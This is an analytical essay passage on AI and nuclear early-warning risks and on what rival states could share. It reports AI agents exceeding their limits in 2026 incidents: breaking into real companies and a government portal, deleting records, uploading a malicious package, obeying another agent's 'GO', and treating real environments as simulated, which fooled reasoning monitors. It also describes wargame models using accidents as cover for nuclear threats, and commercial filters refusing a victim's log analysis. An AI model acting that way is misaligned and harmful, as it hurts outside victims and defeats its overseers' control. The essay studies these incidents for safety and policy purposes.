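AI companies have had trouble of this kind themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found a security issue involving another company's developer tool. Abraham (2026), in *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool*, reports that OpenAI had to protect the process it uses to certify its Mac applications as genuine, but found no sign that anyone had altered its software. Customers can use such a certificate to check who released a program, but not whether anyone tampered with it before release.

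Attackers can also use datasets to break into systems. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers download models and datasets, by hiding code in a dataset that the platform's machines then ran. The company checked the software it publishes and found it clean. If the intruders had changed that software, they could have reached many customers through one break-in. A third party could have reached governments this way without attacking any of them directly.

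Governments can isolate their most sensitive systems and inspect the parts that go into them. Inspection works better for a small warning program than for a large language model, whose maker may be unable to list everything it was trained on.

### Theft of models

Anyone who copies a model's parameters, also called its weights, has the model. The theft does not change the original, so the operator's screen looks the same.

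Someone who steals a model can test attacks on it unobserved, for as long as they like. Avin and Amadae describe how attackers with no access to a program's code can find flaws by sending it huge numbers of inputs. Somebody would probably notice this on a live military system, but nobody can on a stolen copy, so an armed group that had stolen a state's image classifier could test decoys against it until they worked. Attackers can also imitate a model without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, as American agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. This is mainly a risk for commercial models, since outsiders cannot query a warning system.

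Bucknall and colleagues list several defences that need more research, including cryptography designed for very large models, tamper-resistant hardware, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a developer protects its weights without seeing them. None of these helps once someone has stolen the weights. The owner can train a replacement, but a new model trained on the same data may share the old one's weaknesses.

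### AI agents that broke into real systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser. In the problems described so far, a person intends the harm, but an agent can also do harm that nobody intended. Such harm is a safety failure for the agent's developer and a security breach for the victim.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions set a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, carried out a supply-chain attack with no human attacker involved, by uploading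 a malicious package to the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models also described the test as a simulation, which was correct in this case.

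The OpenAI case involved many agents at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing models on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and searched other organisations' computers for answers, including Hugging Face's. Of the problems they discussed during the incident, 93% came from the unsolved 198. Many agents carried on even though they already had an answer that would have earned full marks, because they wrongly expected the grading program to check their method too.

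Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then proceeded when another agent posted "GO". If agents accept orders from one another this easily, an outsider might be able to give them orders too.

Both companies had switched off safeguards for these tests. OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same problems, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. An Australian case weakens that reassurance, at least for OpenAI's models. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* recounts how, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines could not get some of the data it was looking for, so it broke into a government statistics portal and opened non-public files. It did not reach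 individual medical records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes agents probing three other sites for weaknesses, on a small scale, after ordinary requests had failed.

Better isolation would have prevented some of these incidents, but agents are useful largely because they can act on outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A military agent built for cyber operations would also need such access, and would probably run without the filters of a commercial product.

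### Why the victim could not tell an accident from an attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible, shows how much a capable victim can learn about an intrusion. The company detected it without outside help, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but could not tell which model was involved. It treated the intrusion as an attack and reported it to the police.

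The intruder's methods did little to identify who was behind the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* judges that the intruder's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar. The route did not help identify the attacker either. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the agents had worked from computers that an unrelated customer of the cloud company Modal had rented and left open to anyone on the internet. A careful state would also attack through somebody else's machines, as the attacker does in a scenario that Avin and Amadae wrote seven years earlier.

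If an accident and an attack are equally likely to leave the same traces, the traces cannot change the odds between them. A government that thought an attack three times as likely as an accident before examining the logs should think the same afterwards. Its judgement then depends on what it already believed about its rival, and in a crisis it will believe the worst. It also has to consider that someone else may have taken over the rival's agent. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution raises all three possibilities in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which warns that leaders might have only minutes to decide.

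The agent's owner may not know what happened either. OpenAI did not realize its agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident until nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It discovered the Australian break-in after 54 days and took another 30 to tell the government, which it did by writing to a public mailbox. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. If a rival urgently questioned a government about an incident, the government could honestly deny responsibility and turn out to be wrong, and the rival would probably think it had lied.

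Even complete records may not be enough to establish what an agent was doing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures because the models had described their targets as simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. Anthropic had the transcripts, the models and the ability to rerun the events. A rival government would have none of these, and a state would be reluctant to hand over a military agent for inspection.

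Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The channel for AI incidents that the two presidents agreed on in September 2026 would help either government deny an attack faster, but would not prove that the denial was true.

None of the 2026 incidents is reported to have reached a nuclear or military network, and states keep their most sensitive systems off the internet. Intrusions are more likely in the satellites, logistics and civilian networks around those systems, but they could still look like preparation for war.

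### Repairing a flaw or keeping it

Rival states both lose if a third party corrupts a warning system, yet each may also want a way into the other's systems. In the scenario by Avin and Amadae, one country collects information about flaws in another's nuclear command network so that it can monitor or disrupt the network later. It could no longer use a flaw it reported, because the rival would repair it.

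Suppose a flaw is worth V to a state as a weapon, and there is a chance q that someone else will exploit it first, causing the state a loss of L. Other things being equal, the state gains by reporting the flaw if q × L is greater than V. If L is 100 times V, the state gains by reporting when q exceeds 1%.

AI probably raises q. OpenAI's agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws within days, and the company expects many other models, including open ones, to reach a similar level soon. A flaw that many can find is also likely to be repaired sooner, which lowers V. Both changes favour reporting the flaw, though no government can measure q or V well.

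In nuclear warning, a country can suffer a large loss from a flaw that exists only in its rival's system. A flaw that would let the United States blind a Russian radar might also let someone else fill the radar's screen with false missiles, and Russia would direct its response at the United States. Using such a flaw for spying is also risky, because if Russia discovered the intrusion during a crisis, it could reasonably take it for the start of a disarming strike.

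The balance between common and private interests differs from problem to problem:

| Problem | Interest that rivals share | What one of them might want to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | Preventing a third party from faking signs of an attack | Decoys and camouflage that work on the other's sensors |
| Data poisoning | Protecting public data on which both train models | A trigger that it planted itself |
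| Compromised suppliers | Protecting open-source software that both use | Access through the other's private suppliers |
| Theft of models | Keeping military models away from armed groups | Its own espionage |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Preventing a conflict that neither ordered | The option of calling a deliberate attack an accident |

Data poisoning and AI agents that exceed their instructions seem to be the best subjects for joint work. A state that poisons the public web endangers its own models and those of its allies, and no government gains when its agents attack without orders. An attacker can benefit from claiming that an attack was an accident, but the claim becomes less convincing each time someone uses it. Deceptive inputs are much harder to discuss, because hiding forces from an enemy's sensors is an ordinary part of war, and mobile missiles need to hide to survive.

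### Which defensive knowledge is cheapest to exchange

States risk the least by sharing general findings from public models. The experiment with 250 documents revealed nothing about any state's systems, yet it showed that keeping poisoned text to a tiny percentage of the training data is not enough to protect a model. Researchers from rival countries could repeat it with larger models or civilian satellite images, and compare ways of finding a trigger they don't already know. Attackers would read the results too, but a capable attacker could run the same experiments in secret.

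States can also share accounts of accidents in civilian AI systems with little risk to their secrets. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and reported a weakness in its own monitoring. When it later tested its monitors on the incidents, those that act while a model is running reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Any state that plans to supervise one AI system with another could use this finding, and sharing it reveals no secrets.

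Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperation between rivals is less risky on protocols and verification methods than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. States could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain. They could also write common standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own implementations private, as they already do in cryptography. Governments and companies would still try to write these standards to their own advantage, as they do with other standards.

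Jointly built software is riskier, because a participant could hide a backdoor in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The riskiest things to share are the results of attacks on a state's own systems. A list of images that deceive a state's classifier would be very useful in a joint study, but an enemy could use the same images to deceive that classifier.

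Some defensive tools already cross borders without any agreement. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines so that no data left the company. Running a model this way requires little trust in the supplier to protect secrets, but users still need to be confident that nobody has planted a trigger in the model.

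## How people and AI systems fail together in a crisis

Governments that promise human control are relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes. People can fail in three ways. Automation bias may lead them to accept a wrong output. They may reject a correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Or they may recognise the mistake but need more time to take over than the situation allows. Reducing one kind of failure can make another worse, since an officer who learns to doubt the system will also doubt its correct warnings and take longer to check them.

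### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement, so more distrust of machines would not have prevented the shootdown.

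Patriot crews in Iraq erred in the other direction in 2003. In two friendly-fire incidents, the US Army's highly automated system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In its introduction to a study by the army psychologist John Hawley, CNAS (2017) attributes the incidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn add in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that an automated decision aid made the initial error, and that the army had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The army had therefore largely decided how far to trust the system before any aircraft appeared.

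A machine with this default proceeds unless the crew stops it in time. To stop it, they have to notice that something is wrong, work out what the machine has been doing, decide what to do instead, and do it. If these steps take 20, 60, 40 and 10 seconds, the crew needs 130 seconds, and an override button won't help if the machine acts after two minutes. Practice may shorten the steps, but a long run of correct outputs probably lengthens the first two, because people stop paying attention to a process that never seems to need them.

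### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including all of the P5. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

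People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If they are right, a short introductory course could leave officers more prone to automation bias than no course. But the differences are modest, and the figures include switches to correct answers. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

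Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for skill and AI background.

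Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their distrust of correct advice. This part of the evidence is weak. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

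The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Honest test results could therefore help trained officers decide when to trust a system. But the descriptions in the experiment were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so an inflated test report might mislead trained officers more than untrained people.

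Neither experiment measured how long a person needs to take over from a machine, and neither could detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alert. These errors may be more common with more reliable machines. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

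### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The press reported that about 120 children were killed, and more than 150 people may have died in all. Most public information about the causes comes from officials who anonymously described an internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg.

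The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* traces the error to a database. It reports that the site had once belonged to a military compound and that American records still listed it that way. Satellite images showed a wall, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

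The pace of the campaign then left little time to find the mistake. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets, reduced hours of preparation to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

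Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Both accounts could be true, because staff may have relied on the software for a check it was never meant to perform. Palantir has since added tools that look for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some.

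An investigation into the strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved, but the Pentagon had yet to release the results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The full investigation was still unpublished when The New Indian Express reported on the officials' account.

If the officials are right, Minab was an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the target was sound. AI may not have been necessary for the disaster, because people working quickly from the same database could have made the same mistake. The New Indian Express also says that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. The American commander said that humans kept the final authority over targets, so the strike appears to have met the usual definition of human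 control.

### How two warning systems can feed each other's alarms

In the cases so far, a single state misread the situation. When two rivals both use automated warning systems, a mistake by one can produce real evidence of a threat for the other. For example, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, might each have a model that estimates whether the other is preparing to attack.

1. A's model mistakes a routine exercise at one of B's missile bases for preparations to launch.
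2. As a precaution, A moves its mobile launchers out of their garrisons.
3. B's model correctly detects the movement and raises its estimate of an attack. B moves its own launchers.
4. A's model reports that B's launchers are leaving their bases. A's officers check the satellite images and find that this is true.
5. A's officers conclude that the first alarm was right and raise the alert again.

The only error in this chain occurs at the first step. In 1979 NORAD's officers recognised a false alarm by checking raw sensor data, but here the raw data supports the alarm. To catch the error, A's officers would have to realise that their own precaution had caused what they were seeing.

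A simple calculation shows when such a chain dies out. Let a be the number of steps by which A raises its alert for every step it sees B take, and let b be the same number for B. If A mistakenly goes up one step, B responds with b steps, A responds to those with a × b more, and so on. A's total rise is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab), provided that ab is less than 1.

If a and b are both 0.5, A ends up 1.3 steps higher, and the crisis fades. If both are 0.9, a one-step mistake leaves A 5.3 steps higher. If ab is 1 or more, the alerts keep rising until something outside the calculation stops them. A cautious system on one side does not guarantee safety. If a is 0.6 but b is 2, ab is 1.2, so the alerts still keep rising.

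The formula is only an illustration, since real alerts move in jumps and people can interrupt them. But it shows why it isn't enough for each state to test its own system separately. A's engineers can measure a in their own laboratory, but the outcome depends on ab, and they can only guess at b. Speed adds to the danger because two automated systems could go round this loop several times before either leader joins a call.

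Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes close to testing this. Payne, of King's College London, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Some models then exploited the confusion. One reasoned that because its opponent would think the accident was deliberate, it could use the accident as cover for nuclear threats.

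### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers began studying such games because armed forces were experimenting with language models for planning. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 types of action. They tested five models in three scenarios. All of the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, even in the scenario with no initial conflict. In that scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe current ones.

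Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games. In each turn, each side chose an action without seeing the other's. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, twice because a random accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the level it had chosen.

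Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. But testing GPT-5.2 only without time pressure would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), reported much less alarming results. The researchers asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They filled in the names of real countries and asked every question five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

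Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from how the studies counted nuclear use. A game in Payne's study involved about 31 decisions and counted toward the 95% if it included even one nuclear strike. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, the chance of at least one use in 31 decisions would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest of the gap is probably due to the set-up, since Payne's models were trying to win a worsening conflict, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one piece of advice.

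For a government that wants an adviser, the inconsistency Jensen and colleagues found may be more worrying than the models' aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once will not notice the inconsistency, and one who wants a particular answer can keep asking until it appears. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

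Such games are useful for testing whether a model's advice changes when it should not. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The test also shows how artificial these games can be. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the researchers presented the choice as a contest over a fictional resource called "oranium". Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them ended the game, so a strike could not lead to retaliation.

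Games of this kind cannot show how often a real command system would use nuclear weapons, because real systems have officers, procedures and several levels of authority between advice and an order. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their figures cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people. They cite an earlier US-China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

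### Why leaders are unlikely to delegate a launch

Leaders have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. Delegating it would hand their greatest power to software that an enemy might corrupt, and they could not undo a mistake. Jensen and colleagues write that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control. Their count adds Russia and India to the five states that had done so by October 2025.

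A few incentives, however, favor automation. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a response that does not depend on them. Payne also cites survey experiments suggesting that automation could make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

Leaders will probably keep the launch order in human hands. The stages before the order are less likely to stay there, because staff can adopt software without asking a president, such as tools that rank intelligence reports or shorten a list of options. This is why experts worry about losing *effective* control even where a human formally decides, as the Arms Control Association notes in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

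### How to measure human control

Diplomats and lawyers often demand "meaningful human control", but the phrase means little until somebody measures that control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that operators need enough time to understand incoming information and decide, and that armed forces have to weigh that time against the advantage of acting quickly. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) adds that people must be able to reject a model's output without disrupting the rest of the work, and to see which model and data produced it.

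*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns such conditions into a score. Its illustrative weights are 25% for how well a state understands a system, 25% for how well it can predict the system's behaviour, 30% for whether people can override it, and 10% each for the time they have to intervene and their ability to audit its decisions afterwards. Adding these parts together is a mistake, at least for nuclear warning, because a system with zero for time and full marks for everything else would score 90%, even though nobody could intervene before it acted. Judging a system by its lowest mark would be safer, since an operator needs time, information and the power to refuse all at once.

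Testers could measure these directly by putting crews in front of a simulated system and planting faults in it:

| What to measure | How to test it | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Compare how long crews take to notice a fault, understand it and take over with how long the system waits | The override exists only on paper |
| Information shown | Check whether crews can find the fault from what is on their screens | Crews have to take the output on trust |
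| Ability to refuse | Mix correct and wrong recommendations, and count how often crews reject each kind | Crews accept errors or discard good warnings |

Testers should measure how often crews reject correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. In 100 drills with 10 wrong recommendations, a crew that rejected everything would catch all 10 errors but also discard 90 correct recommendations. Testers should also count the steps that a refusal requires. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a written justification and a call to a superior, crews under pressure will accept more recommendations.

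Rare errors are hard to simulate realistically. The warning model in the earlier example raised a false alarm about once every eleven years, so most officers would finish a posting without seeing one. A crew that sees a fault in every tenth drill will be more alert than it would be on an ordinary night. A realistic test would need long, dull sessions with hardly any faults. These would be expensive, but they would come closer to measuring how crews perform on ordinary nights, which is what governments rely on.

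### What officers and scientists from rival states could test together

The aircraft-recognition task would be easy to start with. It uses simple pictures, reveals nothing about any state's equipment, and has already worked with civilians in all of the P5. Military academies in several countries could give it to their cadets under the same rules. They could add rounds in which the adviser gives no advice, to measure errors of omission, and rounds in which the cadet has to take over from a machine that is already acting. If one academy's cadets did clearly better, the others could study how it trains them.

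Joint work would be most valuable for studying how two states' warning systems can raise each other's alarm, because no state can test both sides alone. Teams from two rival states could each build a simple warning model for a fictional country, connect the models through a simulated world, and measure how strongly each reacts to the other. They could then try remedies such as a compulsory pause before each new alert level, or a message explaining that a military movement is a response to one by the other side. A team might build a model that reacts less strongly than its government's real system, but each government could still use the method privately to test its own system against a range of guesses about its rival's.

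Language models are also a suitable subject for joint research. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, but only in English. Researchers from China, Russia, France, India and Pakistan could translate them and check whether the models' advice changes with the language. They could also put the same questions to retired officers from each country to supply the missing human comparison. An existing forum such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, where American and Chinese experts discuss AI and security, could bring the participants together.

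Joint research would have to exclude the true reaction times of nuclear crews, because an attacker who knew how long a rival's officers take to confirm a warning would know how much time there was to strike before they responded. Researchers could avoid this problem by having cadets and retired officers follow invented procedures, although crews on duty might behave differently.

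## What rival nuclear states have shared before

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on a few dangerous technologies while keeping thousands of warheads ready to use on each other. People who favour joint work on AI often cite these cases, which differ a good deal. In one, the United States told the Soviet Union about a safety device. In another, scientists from both countries measured the same nuclear explosions. Two later programmes sent American weapons scientists to Russian and Chinese laboratories, and both ended for political reasons.

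### Locks on nuclear weapons

CSET cites as a precedent permissive action links, the coded locks that guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. The United States also had reason to want them on Soviet weapons, because a Soviet officer acting alone, or a thief with a stolen warhead, could have started a war that neither government wanted.

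Accounts differ on what Washington gave Moscow. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" in the early 1960s. CSET mentions only an offer to share, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says the United States passed on general concepts. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, publicly described the American approach to controlling nuclear weapons at a symposium in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it.

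None of these accounts describes American hardware going into Soviet weapons. If the United States shared only the concept, Soviet engineers still had to design their own lock, and the United States revealed little about its warheads. The case is then a good precedent for telling a rival that a safeguard exists and roughly how it works, but a poor one for joint research, because the two countries did no research together. Bucknall and colleagues treat it as unilateral sharing, which was possible because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

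The United States was later less willing to help China. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with nuclear weapon locks, and he passed the request on, as Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

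The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to give weapons to anyone, but its ban on assistance covers only states it does not recognise as nuclear-armed, and China is one of the five it recognises. By 1994, Los Alamos suspected that China might have got help with the locks from Russia instead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bigger obstacle with Pakistan, which it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but had withheld, for legal reasons, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of warheads. Pakistani officials also worried that American parts might contain a hidden switch to disable their warheads. A state may therefore refuse a safety device that another state wants to share if it can't tell what else the device does.

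### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to verify compliance.

The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, reports that the State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, with 95% confidence. A test of exactly 150 kilotons, the treaty limit, could therefore look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons, so the Soviet Union could appear to be violating the treaty even when it was complying.

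The Reagan administration wanted to use a more intrusive method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole near the bomb and lower a cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. A recorder at the surface keeps sending electrical pulses down the cable, and they reflect from the point where it is crushed. As the shock wave climbs, the pulses come back sooner, which shows how fast the wave is moving.

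Speed then gives the size of the explosion. In a simplified model, the energy W is proportional to u²R³, where R is the distance the wave has travelled and u is the speed of the rock just behind it. The wave itself moves at a speed of

D = A + Bu,

where A and B depend on the rock. (For granite, A is about 2.8 kilometres a second and B about 1.45.) An inspector who assumes the wrong rock will calculate the wrong yield, so the host has to share its geology as well as give access to the site. The State Department expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at the main Soviet test site, which would narrow the range for a 150-kiloton test to between about 115 and 195. But nobody had tried it there.

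Soviet scientists preferred seismic measurement, and diplomats could not settle the argument, so the two governments decided to try the methods on real explosions. *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* (Los Angeles Times) gives the planned size as 100 to 150 kilotons, close to the limit in dispute. They exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), scientists from both countries would measure the explosions at both sites and discuss the results.

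The governments shared their test sites, information about the rock and the measurements, but not the designs of their bombs, which limited the methods they could use. Radiochemical analysis, which determines the yield from the explosion's debris, can also reveal how the bomb was built, so experts did not usually consider it for monitoring treaties. Even the CORRTEX cable posed a risk because it could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, from which a skilled analyst could learn about the weapon. American engineers had therefore designed the recorder not to capture that information, and Lamb points out that the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. Monitoring staff also had to be on site for about ten weeks while the hosts prepared a test. The United States drew up detailed plans for such visits and judged the security risk acceptable.

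The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* puts the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and reports that the Soviet side invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, so they could drill the hole to their exact standard. This was a sensible concession, because the Americans would have had trouble trusting a result from a hole they had not drilled.

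Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The technical gain was probably modest. Lamb cites a study in which the best seismic methods would also be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 once calibrated to the Soviet test site. The experiment may therefore have done more to settle the dispute over the measurements than to improve them. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, a few weeks before the treaty came into force.

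Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result of the experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. There is some evidence for this, because both sides trace their later laboratory cooperation to the experiment, although participants do tend to say such things about projects they enjoyed.

### American scientists in Russia's weapons laboratories

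When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear laboratories ran short of money, and American officials feared that plutonium, warheads or weapons scientists would end up elsewhere. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992, and the American and Russian laboratories began working together directly. The US government paid for much of the security work under a programme named after Senators Nunn and Lugar.

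The Americans helped their Russian counterparts guard and account for nuclear material. The laboratories also did basic physics together, including experiments that used explosives to generate very strong pulses of electricity. A 1994 agreement allowed them to exchange unclassified information about keeping warheads safe and secure. Warhead designs remained off limits, although each side had a lot of experience that the other would have liked to see. By Hecker's count, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715.

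The two sides were nearly equal, which helped because each had something to teach the other. Hecker thinks basic science is always the best place to start because it lets people build a working relationship before they approach sensitive subjects.

Russia's need for money also helped, but as its finances recovered, it became less willing to accept American visitors at its nuclear sites. Relations broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that December Russian officials told the United States they would end most of the joint security work. In 2016 Russia also suspended an agreement on nuclear research. The programme lasted about two decades and probably made nuclear theft less likely, but the personal ties it created could not keep it going after the two governments fell out.

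### The Chinese exchanges and the Cox Report

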